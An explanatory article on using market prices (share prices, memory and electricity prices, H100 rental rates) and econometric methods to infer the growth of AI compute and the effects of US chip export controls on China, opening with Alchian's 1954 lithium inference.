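# Inferring AI Compute Growth and Chip Restrictions from Market Prices

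## What a price can reveal, and the 1954 lithium case

AI compute is the processing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia. No public register counts these chips, and governments do not always disclose which ones they have allowed across their borders. But building an AI data centre requires buying chips, memory, electricity and equipment, and export controls change who can buy restricted goods. An export control is a government rule that bans the sale of a product to certain countries or buyers, or requires a licence for it. Both the purchases and the controls affect market prices, so prices can provide evidence of them. The economist Armen Alchian gave an early demonstration of this kind of inference in the 1950s, when he used share prices to work out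 which metal fuelled the new American hydrogen bomb.

### Alchian's inference

Alchian worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California that advised the US Air Force. Its economists knew that the government was developing a hydrogen bomb and that some uncommon metal was essential to it, but RAND's physicists would not tell them which. Newhard (2014), in *The stock market speaks*, reconstructs what happened next from two accounts that Alchian gave decades later. Alchian looked up which companies made lithium, beryllium, thorium and thallium in a Commerce Department yearbook, then asked a stockbroker for their share prices. Only the Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen steeply. Alchian circulated a memorandum about this among his colleagues. Within days the head of RAND told him to withdraw it, and no copy survives.

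Newhard replicated the study using share prices from old issues of the Wall Street Journal. The replication focuses on Castle Bravo, the 1 March 1954 test at Bikini Atoll in which the United States first exploded a hydrogen bomb fuelled with solid lithium deuteride.

| Company or index | Change in March 1954 | Change over 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Lithium Corporation of America (lithium) | +28% | +461% |
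| Metal Hydrides (thorium) | +20% | +62% |
| American Smelting and Refining (thallium) | +15% | +61% |
| Beryllium Corporation (beryllium) | −5% | +64% |
| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +2% | +43% |

The lithium share rose in the weeks after the test, not on the day itself. The first official statement mentioned only an "atomic device", and two days after the explosion the price was slightly lower than before. It then climbed, fastest after the New York Times reported on 14 March that the device had been a hydrogen bomb, and on 23 March it was 48% above its level before the test. Newhard takes the slow rise as a sign of secret information spreading gradually. But newspaper reports may be a simpler explanation for part of it. On 28 January the Wall Street Journal had reported that lithium was the key to a new top-secret hydrogen bomb, so by mid-March an attentive reader could have made the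 connection without knowing any secrets.

Alchian's own memory of the figures does not match the newspapers. In one account he recalled a share that went from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December 1953, a memorandum in January, a successful test in February, and a stable price afterwards. In the other, the price rose from $2 to around $10, starting in about September. The February date is a minor discrepancy, since it was still 28 February in Washington when the bomb went off. His prices are less accurate. The share touched a low of $3.50 in mid-September 1953, ended the year at $5.125 and did not pass $13 until three weeks after the test. It did not stabilise afterwards, and finished 1954 at $28.75. If Alchian did write in January, he had seen a much smaller rise than he later described. The share had gained about half from its September low by the end of 1953, plus whatever part of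 January's further 49% rise had already happened.

Struby tests this earlier period in *Explosive returns*, a paper for teaching economics students. He treats the share's average weekly return between January and July 1953 as normal, then adds up the abnormal returns from August onwards. An abnormal return is the part of a share's price change that its usual behaviour does not explain. For Lithium Corporation, the running total became statistically significant in mid-November and stayed so until mid-December, apart from a dip at the end of November, which supports Alchian's observation.

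The finding is fragile, though. When Struby ends the estimation period in June instead of July, the weekly result is significant only at the 10% level. When the estimate of normal returns includes the last nine months of 1954, the abnormal returns are mostly insignificant until late March 1954, after the test. This is because the share's daily sensitivity to movements in the Dow later more than tripled, from 0.42 to 1.42. Struby allows that those later months may still contain the effect of the bomb, which would make them a poor guide to normal behaviour.

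There was also a confounder, an unrelated cause that moves the same price as the event one is trying to detect. On 30 November 1953 Lithium Corporation reported nine-month earnings of 26 cents a share, against 3 cents a year earlier. Someone who knew those earnings early had good reason to buy in mid-November, even without knowing anything about bombs. Demand for lithium in greases and ceramics was growing as well. Alchian was right, but his evidence justified little more than a strong suspicion. Economists retell the case because his answer was correct, and they would probably not have written about a similar memorandum that named the wrong metal.

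### Why it worked

The question had only a few possible answers, and each corresponded to a different company. Lithium Corporation was also tiny, with net sales of $2.3 million in 1953, and lithium was its main business, so a government order for bomb fuel could transform it. Its sales doubled in 1955 and nearly doubled again in 1956. Newhard leaves Westinghouse, Monsanto and DuPont out of the comparison because they were so large and diversified that their interests in these metals would hardly have affected their share prices.

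The market also needed informed buyers. American courts did not rule against trading on inside information until the Texas Gulf Sulphur case in the 1960s, so an engineer or supplier who had heard about the fuel could act on it. Nobody has shown that any did, but the share price rose from $5.125 to $8.875 in the two months before the test, which is consistent with such buying.

Whether a company resembles Lithium Corporation depends on the question being asked, as Nvidia's shares in 2026 show. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, and then stopped shipping them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Its total revenue that quarter was $115.8 billion, according to 黃 (2026), *黃仁勳一走風向就變了！代理執行長證實：輝達H200停止銷往中國*, on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. The licensed China trade was therefore about 2% of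 the business, and the effect of losing it could easily be hidden by everything else that moves the share price in a given week. The share price is a much better gauge of worldwide demand for AI chips, because data-centre products brought in $107.6 billion, or 93% of revenue.

### Gradual growth and sudden restrictions

An analyst may want to know how fast the compute build-out is going, meaning the growth in the physical stock of AI chips and the data centres that house them. Everyone knows the build-out is happening, but its size is unknown and changes over months and years. To estimate it from a price, the analyst also needs an elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity demanded or supplied when the price changes by one percent. An enormous build-out may barely move the price if suppliers can expand easily, while a modest one may double it if they cannot.

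Detecting a chip restriction is closer to Alchian's problem, because the question is whether the flow of chips to some buyer changed on a particular date. The natural procedure is to compare the price before and after that date, and to compare it with other prices that the restriction should not have affected.

What a price can reveal depends a lot on whether the event is public. On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export controls, announced a new rule on remote access to AI chips in a press release (BIS, 2026). Nobody needs a price to learn that such an event happened. The price can show how much the event matters to buyers and sellers, but only in part, because traders may have expected the rule and acted on it earlier.

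Other events stay hidden for months. By 11 May 2026 the same bureau had approved exports of 879,868 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to companies with Chinese ties. A House of Representatives committee made the figure public only on 19 November, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Anyone trying that summer to detect the approvals from prices would have had to infer both that something had happened and when. Smuggling and a company's unannounced decision to stop selling pose the same difficulty.

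### From the chip factory to the powered data centre

Nvidia and its rivals design chips but do not manufacture them. A foundry, a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs, prints the circuits on silicon wafers. For the most advanced AI chips, the foundry is nearly always run by the Taiwanese company TSMC. Memory makers supply the fast memory that sits beside the processor, packaging firms join and test the parts, and server makers build the packaged chips into servers. The main buyers are hyperscalers (very large general cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft) and neoclouds (smaller companies that mainly rent out GPUs). They put the servers in buildings that need transformers, cooling and a lot of electricity.

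Some links in this chain produce prices that outsiders can see. Chip designers and foundries mostly keep wafer prices private. Memory trades more openly, at a spot price for immediate purchases and a contract price for deliveries over a quarter or longer. Cloud companies quote hourly rates for renting a GPU, and the market's forecast of those rates can be reflected in futures contracts, which are tradable agreements that settle on the price of something at a later date. Electricity has its own price, and some regions also have a capacity price, which a grid operator pays generators to be available in a future year, separate from payment for the electricity they produce. Where an export control divides the market, the same chip or server can cost more in China than elsewhere, and this difference is called the price gap. Most of the large companies along the chain also have listed shares.

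These prices reflect different time horizons. A spot price responds to this week's shortage, while a share price depends on profits that investors expect years from now, so the two can move in opposite directions. A restriction can also affect several links in the supply chain at once. The November 2026 rule affects chip designers, foundries, packaging firms and data-centre operators, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

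### US chip controls on China, 2022 to 2026

- October 2022: The United States began to require licences for exports of the most powerful AI chips to China, and refused them by default. Nvidia's A100 has been off limits since then, as C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* notes.
- November 2023: A further rule kept the licence requirement, changed the performance thresholds that decide which chips it covers, and extended it to companies with headquarters in restricted countries, wherever they operate. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* sets out the changes.
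- January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system in tiers. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it.
- April 2025: The Trump administration halted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to fit within the earlier limits. It reversed the decision three months later, according to Becher (2025), in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
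- January 2026: BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, a stronger Nvidia chip, and its equivalents from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.
- May 2026: The bureau confirmed that the 2023 requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad still applied, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains.
- 17 November 2026: Nvidia said that it was no longer shipping licensed chips to China. It gave no reason.
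- 19 November 2026: The remote-access rule took effect. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China. The rule also added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for American-owned buyers, and formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

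In December 2026, American companies can still apply to sell H200-class chips to China, but Nvidia is not shipping any. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that older chips needed no further restrictions.

This history is awkward for anyone reading prices, because a price in China responds to the chips that arrive rather than to the rule in force, and supply did not change on the legal dates. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that six months after the January rule, a Commerce Department official told Congress that H200 exports had so far been minimal. Spread over the 879,868 approved chips, the $2.4 billion in shipments that followed would come to about $2,700 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so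 most of the approved chips cannot have been in those shipments. Restricted chips meanwhile kept reaching China by other routes. C4ADS found at least 56 of them in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutions between July 2025 and mid-January 2026.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it gives a way to decide how much a price movement should count. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 19 mean one chance in favour for every nineteen against, which is a probability of one in twenty, or 5%. The rule is:

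posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before looking at the price, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the observation is if the event happened than if it did not.

Suppose that an unannounced tightening of chip exports to China begins in one month out of 20, which makes the prior odds 1 to 19. Suppose also that the price of an AI server in China jumps by a tenth in 40% of the months when controls tighten and in 10% of the months when they do not. If the price jumps this month, the likelihood ratio is 40/10 = 4, so the posterior odds of a tightening are 4 to 19, a probability of about 17%. Counting months gives the same answer. Out of 400 months, 20 bring a tightening and 8 of those show a jump, as do 38 of the other 380, so 8 of the 46 jumps occur in months when controls tighten. The jump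 raises the probability of a tightening from 5% to 17%, which is still unlikely. The likelihood ratio would have to be 19 to make the odds even.

Alchian started with much better odds. With four metals and no reason to prefer any of them, the prior odds on lithium were 1 to 3, and the same ratio of 4 would have raised them to 4 to 3, or 57%. He could have started higher, since *Popular Science* had speculated in 1952 that lithium might go into the bomb. Nvidia's share price, by contrast, is very weak evidence of a halt in licensed sales to China, because a fall of a few percent is almost as likely without a halt as with one. The ratio is therefore close to 1, and the odds hardly change. An analyst with several prices can multiply their ratios, provided that the prices do not share some other cause.

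The hardest figure to estimate is the 10%, the share of ordinary months in which the price jumps anyway. A memory shortage or a fall in the renminbi can raise the price of a server in China with no change in the controls, and an analyst who underestimates how often that happens will get too high a ratio.

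## Separating AI demand from other causes of a price change

The price of memory, electricity or a rented GPU can rise because AI companies want more of it, because other buyers want more, or because suppliers can deliver less. An analyst has to tell these causes apart to know how often a price jumps for reasons unrelated to AI. Economists have worked on this problem for over a century, mainly for crops, metals and oil.

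### The supply and demand algebra

Suppose that buyers would purchase a proportion d more of a good if its price stayed the same, and that sellers would offer a proportion s more. A negative s means that they would offer less. Let e_d be the elasticity of demand and e_s the elasticity of supply, both as positive numbers, and let p and q be the changes in the logarithms of the price and of the quantity sold. For small movements, log changes are nearly the same as percentage changes. (A log change of 0.20 is strictly a rise of 22%, but the difference does not matter here.)

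A price rise of p puts off some buyers, so the quantity they want changes by d − e_d p. It also draws out more supply, so the quantity that sellers offer changes by s + e_s p. The price settles where the two are equal, which gives:

p = (d − s) / (e_d + e_s)

q = (e_s d + e_d s) / (e_d + e_s)

Take a good for which e_d is 0.5 and e_s is 0.1, so that neither buyers nor sellers respond much to the price.

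| What happened | Price | Quantity | Total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI buyers, with 30% of the market, want 40% more | +20% | +2% | +22% |
| All the other buyers want about 17% more | +20% | +2% | +22% |
| Sellers offer 12% less | +20% | −10% | +10% |
| Demand rises 12% and supply falls 6% | +30% | −3% | +27% |

A 12% rise in demand and a 12% fall in supply both raise the price by 20%. An analyst can tell them apart by the quantity, which grows 2% after the rise in demand and shrinks 10% after the fall in supply. But the quantity doesn't show whether the extra demand came from AI buyers or from everyone else. Total demand rises 12% if AI buyers, who make up 30% of the market, want 40% more, or if the other 70% of buyers want about 17% more. The analyst needs information about who is buying to distinguish these two cases.

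The price change depends on the elasticities as much as on the shifts. If e_s were 1 instead of 0.1, the same 12% rise in demand would raise the price by only 8%. Supply usually becomes more elastic with time because producers can build new capacity. Ramachandran (2026), in *Inference with Granular Instruments in Large Panels*, cites estimates for American natural gas ranging from 0.09 in the short run to 0.81 in the long run. A price that is still 20% higher after several years therefore indicates a much larger increase in demand than a price that rose 20% this month.

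### Observing the quantity

An analyst who knows the quantity as well as the price can rearrange the two equations to get d = q + e_d p and s = q − e_s p. Without the elasticities, the analyst can still use the signs of p and q. The economist Adam Shapiro does this for American consumer prices in the San Francisco Fed's *How Much Do Supply and Demand Drive Inflation?* (2022). For each of more than 100 categories of spending, he predicts each month's price and quantity from the previous ten years of data. He labels a category demand-driven if both are above or both are below their predictions, supply-driven if one is above and the other below, and ambiguous if either is too close to its prediction to call. By this method, supply explained about half of the gap between inflation in April 2022 and its pre-pandemic level, and demand explained about a third.

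The rule can mislead when both curves move. In the bottom row of the table, the price rises and the quantity falls, so Shapiro's rule would attribute the whole change to supply, although demand accounts for 20 of the 30 percentage points. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Sign Restrictions and Supply-demand Decompositions of Inflation* (2024) calculates how much the signs can establish over a longer period. Let ρ be the correlation between unexpected changes in price and in quantity. If ρ is negative, supply shocks account for between ρ² and all of the variance in the price, so a correlation of −0.5 puts their share anywhere from 25% to 100%. If ρ is positive, their share is between zero and 1 − ρ². The analyst can be sure which side accounts for most of the variance only if ρ² is above 0.5, which requires a correlation above about 0.71 or below about −0.71. Even then, a single month that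 departs from the usual pattern can remain ambiguous.

For AI-related goods, the harder problem is finding a quantity at all, because companies and customs offices mostly publish values, which are prices multiplied by quantities. Chinese chip exports rose 96% by value in the first half of 2026, to $177 billion, but James (2026) notes in *China claims chip exports nearly doubled to $177 billion* that higher memory prices inflated the figure. When demand is inelastic, spending can rise while the quantity falls, as it does in the table when sellers offer 12% less. Unit counts are also a poor measure of computing power, since a GPU sold in 2026 does far more computation than one sold in 2022. And no GPU rental market has the ten years of history that Shapiro's predictions use.

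### Comparison goods

Another approach is to compare the price with that of a good affected by the same confounder but unconnected with AI. If a weaker currency raises the price of all imported electronics in China by 10%, and the price of AI servers there rises by 30%, the analyst attributes the remaining 20 percentage points to something specific to AI servers.

This works only if the confounder would have moved both prices by the same proportion, and a shared cause is not enough to ensure that. For example, a 6% fall in supply raises the price by 10% when the two elasticities add up to 0.6, but by 20% when they add up to 0.3. An analyst can check how closely the two prices moved together before the AI boom, though prices that matched closely in calm years may diverge in a shortage.

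AI demand can also change the price of the comparison good. For example, it can raise the price of consumer memory, which might otherwise be a natural comparison for the memory in AI servers because the same companies make both. *Chip industry warns US against memory market meddling* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AI-driven memory shortage in 2026. During that shortage, chipmakers moved scarce capacity towards more profitable AI products, according to *New report warns AI data center boom squeezes memory-chip supply* (McGreevy, 2026). Suppose that AI demand raised the price of server memory by 20% and, by diverting capacity, the price of consumer memory by 15%. Comparing the two would attribute only 5 percentage points of the increase in server memory prices to AI. A comparison with other computer parts could instead exaggerate the effect of AI, because expensive memory may put people off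 buying computers, which would lower the price of those parts.

### Instruments

Inferring a shift in demand from a price change requires the elasticities, which cannot be read off a plot of prices against quantities. In 1914 the American economist Henry Moore published a statistical "law of demand" for pig iron in which the price rose whenever output did. Philip Wright, reviewing Moore's book a year later, observed that demand for iron rises and falls with business conditions, so Moore had probably measured something closer to a supply curve. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025), an editorial about Wright's 1928 solution to this problem, recounts the episode.

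Wright solved this with an instrument, something that shifts either the supply curve or the demand curve without shifting the other. Weather, for example, affects how much of a crop farmers can sell but has little effect on how much people want to eat. If bad weather typically raises the price by 20% and cuts the quantity by 10%, the elasticity of demand is 10 divided by 20, or 0.5. Demand also changes for other reasons, but those changes average out over many seasons if they are unrelated to the weather. An instrument must have a real effect on the price (relevance) and must affect the quantity only through the curve it is supposed to shift (exclusion).

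Exclusion is difficult to guarantee. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) gives the example of a fish market where bad traffic keeps both sellers and buyers away. Similarly, a power cut at a memory factory reduces supply, but it may also raise demand in the same week if customers who read about it rush to order more. Economists have still found instruments good enough to study the effect of data centres on electricity prices.

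Where a few very large companies or countries dominate a market, unexpected changes specific to one of them can serve as the instrument. Ramachandran studies this technique using copper, oil and gas production by country. The calculation removes the changes common to all countries from each country's output, then averages what is left, weighted by market share. For example, a strike in a country that produces a large part of the world's copper moves the world price but has no obvious link to how much copper buyers want.

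| Commodity | Demand elasticity | Supply elasticity | Rise in demand implied by a 20% price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.148 | 0.141 | 5.8% |
| Crude oil | 0.105 | 0.256 | 7.2% |
| Natural gas | 0.056 | 0.150 | 4.1% |

The last column applies the formula for p, assuming that supply did not shift. Ordinary regression gives copper elasticities of only 0.053 and 0.025, so an analyst using them would infer that demand had grown 1.6% instead of 5.8%. For oil and gas, its estimates imply that demand rises slightly with the price. The better estimates are still imprecise, and neither of the two for natural gas is statistically different from zero at the 5% level.

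The technique looks promising for AI because a handful of hyperscalers do much of the buying and three or four companies make most of the memory. It can fail in less concentrated markets. In Ramachandran's simulations based on the copper market, the typical estimate of supply elasticity fell to 0.001 when the producers were close to equal in size, although the true value was 0.141. But hyperscalers watch one another. If one raises its spending plans and its rivals follow, the increase is no longer an individual surprise, and removing the common movement may remove most of the AI boom. The copper estimates also used 16 years of monthly data, which do not exist for AI chips.

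### Kilian's separation of oil shocks

*Not All Oil Price Shocks Are Alike* (Kilian, 2009) divided changes in the price of oil between three causes, using monthly data from 1973 to 2007 on world oil production, the inflation-adjusted price of oil, and worldwide demand for industrial commodities. Kilian measured demand with an index of the cost of shipping dry cargo such as grain, coal and iron ore. When most ships are at sea, additional cargo pushes freight rates up steeply, so high rates indicate strong demand for raw materials in general.

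Kilian predicted oil production, freight rates and the oil price from the previous 24 months of all three, and treated the prediction errors as surprises. He classed any surprise in production as a supply shock, reasoning that oil producers cannot adjust to a change in demand within a month. He classed any surprise in freight rates that the supply shock did not explain as a shock to general demand, and any surprise in the oil price that neither shock explained as a shock to demand for oil in particular. He argued that this last shock mostly reflected precautionary demand, which comes from buyers who want stocks in case supplies fail.

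He found that general demand drove nearly all of the increase in oil prices after 2002, and that the spike after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 came almost entirely from precautionary demand. Actual losses of production, commonly blamed for the big price rises, had a small effect that faded within a year, partly because other countries pumped more.

Other economists dispute both the method and the results. Kilian assumed that oil supply does not respond to price within the month, and Baumeister and Hamilton (2017) object to treating such assumptions as certain. Caldara, Iacoviello and Cavallo (2016) found that supply shocks and oil-specific demand were equally important on average, while global demand played a minor role. Specialists disagree this much about oil despite decades of production data, so a similar attempt to divide memory or GPU price changes among their causes would need wide error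 margins.

A version for memory chips might use chip output, an index of general demand for electronics, and the memory price, and attribute to AI demand any price change that the first two don't explain. Each step would be open to doubt. Output may respond to demand faster than the method allows, because memory makers can sell from stock or switch production lines between products without building a new factory. AI spending may raise the general index, in which case the method would count some AI demand as general demand. The unexplained part would also combine demand for chips that AI companies install with demand for chips that customers stockpile as a precaution, and an analyst measuring the compute build-out needs to separate the two.

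### Periods when one shock is unusually volatile

*Identification Through Heteroskedasticity* (Rigobon, 2003) shows how to estimate the elasticities without an instrument by using heteroskedasticity, which means that the size of typical shocks changes over time. Data from a single period give three numbers: the variance of the price, the variance of the quantity, and their covariance, which measures how far they move together. There are four unknowns, the two elasticities and the variances of the demand and supply shifts, so there is no unique solution. Two periods with different volatility give six numbers. If the elasticities stay the same, there are also six unknowns, because the second period adds only two new shift variances.

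In the example with a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, suppose that demand and supply shifts each have a variance of 1 in a calm period, which corresponds to typical monthly shifts of about 1%. The price then has a variance of 5.6 and a covariance with quantity of −1.1. In a turbulent period, suppose the variance of demand shifts rises to 10 while that of supply shifts stays at 1. The variance of the price rises to 30.6 and the covariance to 1.4. Regressing quantity on price would give −0.2 in the calm period and about 0.05 in the turbulent one, and neither matches the demand or supply elasticity. Dividing the increase in the covariance, 2.5, by the increase in the variance of the price, 25, gives the supply elasticity of 0.1, because the extra movement came entirely from demand shifts, which move price and quantity along the supply curve.

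*Robust Inference in Models Identified via Heteroskedasticity* (Lewis 2018) explains that the estimates become unreliable when the variances hardly change between the periods, or when several of them change in nearly the same proportion. That could easily happen with AI chips, because surprising AI products, new export controls and factory delays may all come in the same period. *Identifying Shocks via Time-Varying Volatility* (Lewis 2018) says that methods of this family identify shocks only "up to shock order", so the analyst still has to decide which shock is demand. The condition that elasticities stay constant is perhaps the most doubtful for AI goods, because demand is likely to be most volatile during a boom, when factories are already running at full capacity and supply can respond least.

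### Expectations, stockpiling and buying ahead of tariffs

All these methods concern how much people buy, which can differ from how much they use. Kilian's account of 1990 shows that fear of a future shortage can raise a price sharply without any matching change in production. Expectations also affect supply, because a distributor who expects memory to cost more in spring has a reason to hold some back in winter. The price of a component can therefore rise many months before a data centre uses it, and can rise even if the data centre never opens.

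Stockpiling can raise chip demand enough to look like an AI boom. Suppose a chip's buyers usually keep one month's supply and decide to keep two. If they buy the extra month's supply over eight months, demand rises by 12.5% during those months, slightly more than the shift that raised the price by 20% in the table. Price and quantity rise together, so the sign rule correctly indicates higher demand, but the stockpiled chips add no working compute. Once buyers have two months' supply, demand drops back, and the price may fall even though the build-out continues at its old pace.

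Announced taxes and tariffs produce the same pattern around a known date. In *Anticipation, Tax Avoidance, and the Price Elasticity of Gasoline Demand*, Coglianese, Davis and colleagues (2015) found that American drivers buy extra petrol before a tax rise and put off buying before a tax cut, so the tax is not a valid instrument for price. Suppose that sales are normally 100 units a month and that a tax raises the price by 5% from July, which reduces use by 2%, so the true elasticity is 0.4. If buyers move 5 units of their purchases forward into June, sales are 105 in June and 93 in July, a fall of 11%, and the apparent elasticity is about 2.3. Coglianese and colleagues propose including tax changes from the months before and after each purchase in the model, which gave them much lower and more plausible estimates. They add that the problem applies to any market where buyers can store what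 they buy.

Buyers can stockpile chips and memory, so a threatened tariff can raise prices before it takes effect and depress sales afterwards. If buyers in China expect an export control, comparing prices before and after it will understate its effect, because the earlier price already includes their rush to buy. Rental prices are less affected by stockpiling because nobody can store GPU time, although customers who fear a shortage can reserve capacity they do not yet need.

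Inventory data are the best check on stockpiling, since the quantity used equals the quantity bought minus whatever went into storage. Knittel and Pindyck used this reasoning to test whether speculators had driven up the price of oil between 1999 and 2012. Speculation that raises the current price should also increase oil inventories. They compared production, consumption and inventory changes with what speculation would have required, given reasonable elasticities, and concluded that it had little or no effect on the price. The same test for AI chips would need a count of processors that companies have bought but not yet switched on, which buyers rarely publish.

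## GPU rental prices and compute futures

Many companies publish the price of renting one GPU for an hour, which usually includes the server, network and electricity. Nobody publishes a count of working AI processors, and rental prices cannot replace one because they depend on how scarce chips are relative to demand, not on how many exist.

### Why rents can fall while capacity grows

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the total computing power of Nvidia's installed chips had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Suppose this growth continues and the elasticities are 0.5 for demand and 0.1 for supply, as in the earlier example. If customers would want twice as much compute after a year at an unchanged rent, the formula for p gives a 21% fall in rent. With the same build-out, rent rises by 31% if they would want 2.7 times as much.

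Something like the first case happened after 2023. Rents for the H100, Nvidia's main AI chip at the time, dropped steeply while the company's data-centre revenue rose from $47.5 billion in the financial year ending in January 2024 to $115.2 billion the following year. The falling rents did not mean that the build-out had stalled.

Rents also reflect only part of the market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by a chip-industry research firm, divides rentals by contract length. AI developers sign for four or five years and take whole clusters, often of 24,000 GPUs or more. Other AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Short-term rentals are often leftover capacity.

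Short-term rents are very sensitive to changes in total demand when long contracts tie up most chips. For example, if long contracts cover 90% of all chips and nobody releases any of them, a 2% increase in total demand for compute raises demand for the remaining 10% by 20%. Something similar seems to have happened in early 2026, when AI developers renewed the contracts on their existing H100 clusters instead of letting the chips return to the market.

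### H100 rents from 2023 to 2026

In *$2 H100s* (2024), Eugene Cheah of the AI company Featherless wrote that H100s rented for as much as $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage. By October 2024, several resale markets offered them for less than $2. SemiAnalysis puts the low for one-year contracts at $1.70, in October 2025. At that time, most people in the industry expected rents to keep falling as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips arrived, because Blackwell does the same work more cheaply.

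Rents rose instead, and by March 2026 the one-year price was $2.35. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out for every type of GPU, and half the providers it asked for a cluster of 64 older chips had nothing available. The $2.35 may be too low for the end of that month. The same report describes a price above $2 in late January, a rise of 15–20% by mid-to-late February, and another 15–20% expected by the end of March, which together imply a price of at least $2.65.

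The latest reading is from a different index, run by the startup Ornn. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that the index peaked at $2.94 on 25 May 2026 and then fell by 3% to 9%. Leodex does not clearly separate Ornn's index from the derivatives based on it, so these figures deserve less confidence than the SemiAnalysis ones.

| Date | H100 rent per hour | Type of price |
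|---|---|---|
| 2023 | up to about $8 | Highest rents in the shortage |
| October 2024 | under $2 | Resale markets |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) |
| 25 May 2026 | $2.94 | Ornn (Leodex) |
| After 25 May 2026 | about $2.68 to $2.85 | Ornn (Leodex) |

The direction of these movements is clear, but the rows come from more than one index. The difference between $2.35 and $2.94, for example, reflects both a real increase and a change of index.

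The cause of the 2026 rise is not entirely clear. SemiAnalysis attributes it mainly to demand, especially from AI agents that write software and from tools that generate images and video, but it also describes a supply problem. Rising memory prices led server makers to raise the price of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen, and some operators delayed or abandoned new clusters as a result. To that extent, rents rose because the build-out was slower than planned. Customers were also holding on to on-demand GPUs for fear of not getting them back, and some sublet part of their clusters. Keeping idle GPUs as a precaution raises rents without increasing the amount of compute used.

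### Ageing and slack demand

An H100's rental price tends to fall even in a balanced market, because newer chips do the same calculation for less money. An analyst has to subtract this expected decline from the observed price change before judging whether demand is weak.

*To Store or To Regenerate?* (2026) uses Epoch AI's hardware data to estimate that the price of a data-centre GPU per unit of calculating speed falls by about 30% a year for arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI. Newer chips can also work with shorter, less precise numbers, and the price falls by about 41% a year for a buyer who can use the shortest format each chip supports.

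If rents had followed the trend of falling 30% a year, $8 in mid-2023 would have become about $5.10 by October 2024, or about $4.10 at 41% a year. The actual price was under $2, less than half of either figure, so ageing alone cannot explain the drop. The rest seems to come from the end of the shortage.

Long contracts suggest that H100 prices fell much less than the drop from the $8 peak implies. SemiAnalysis heard of contracts renewed in early 2026 at the same rate customers had agreed to two or three years before. If that rate was near the market price of $2.35, the original contracts were far below $8, and only customers in a hurry paid the peak price. If prices had followed the 30% trend, a contract signed at $2.35 in early 2024 would have been worth about $1.26 in October 2025, but the market price never fell below $1.70. By this estimate, the H100 held its value unusually well during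 what most observers thought was a glut.

Ageing also offset part of the later rise. It should have lowered the one-year price from $1.70 in October 2025 to about $1.47 in March 2026. The actual March price of $2.35 was 60% above that, so the market tightened considerably more than the raw 38% price rise suggests. Using the 41% trend instead, the actual price was 72% above the expected one.

These calculations are rough, partly because the trend describes the purchase prices of new chips, while rents also cover electricity, buildings and staff, which do not get 30% cheaper each year. Prices can also depart from the trend. When server prices jumped in early 2026, replacing an old H100 cluster became more expensive, which raised the old cluster's value regardless of any change in demand.

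Comparing rents across chip generations helps distinguish ageing from changes in supply and demand. If H100 rents fall while rents for the newer B200 hold steady, the H100 is probably ageing. If both fall, demand is probably weak or supply has outgrown it. The comparison still depends on the mix of work, because the two chips are only partial substitutes. SemiAnalysis notes that many large models run best on the newest systems, while the H100 can remain the better value for training.

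### Cryptocurrency mining as a confounder

GPU prices rose sharply in two earlier periods because of cryptocurrency mining, not AI. Until September 2022, Ethereum relied on mining, in which computers compete to solve a numerical puzzle and the winner receives new coins. Gaming GPUs were well suited to the puzzle, and miners could pay more for them when the coins were worth more.

The price of ether, Ethereum's coin, rose from about $8 at the start of 2017 to about $1,400 in January 2018. Nvidia's GTX 1070, a gaming card with a launch price of $379, sold for more than $700 in early 2018. Ether then lost over 90% of its value by December, which left shops with cards they could not sell. In January 2019 Nvidia cut its revenue forecast for the quarter from $2.7 billion to $2.2 billion, partly because of this surplus.

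The second episode was harder to interpret at the time. The RTX 3080 went on sale for $699 in September 2020 and resold for more than twice that in 2021. Ether was rising again, towards a peak of about $4,800, but people stuck at home in the pandemic were also buying gaming computers, and chip factories everywhere were short of capacity. Resale prices fell with ether in the first half of 2022. On 15 September, Ethereum switched to a system that needs no mining, and the demand for GPUs to mine ether disappeared.

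The sign rule from the previous section could not have separated miners from gamers. Nvidia's accounts did not separate them either, because the company included sales to miners in its gaming revenue. In May 2022 it paid $5.5 million to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that it had failed to disclose how much mining contributed to that revenue in its 2018 financial year.

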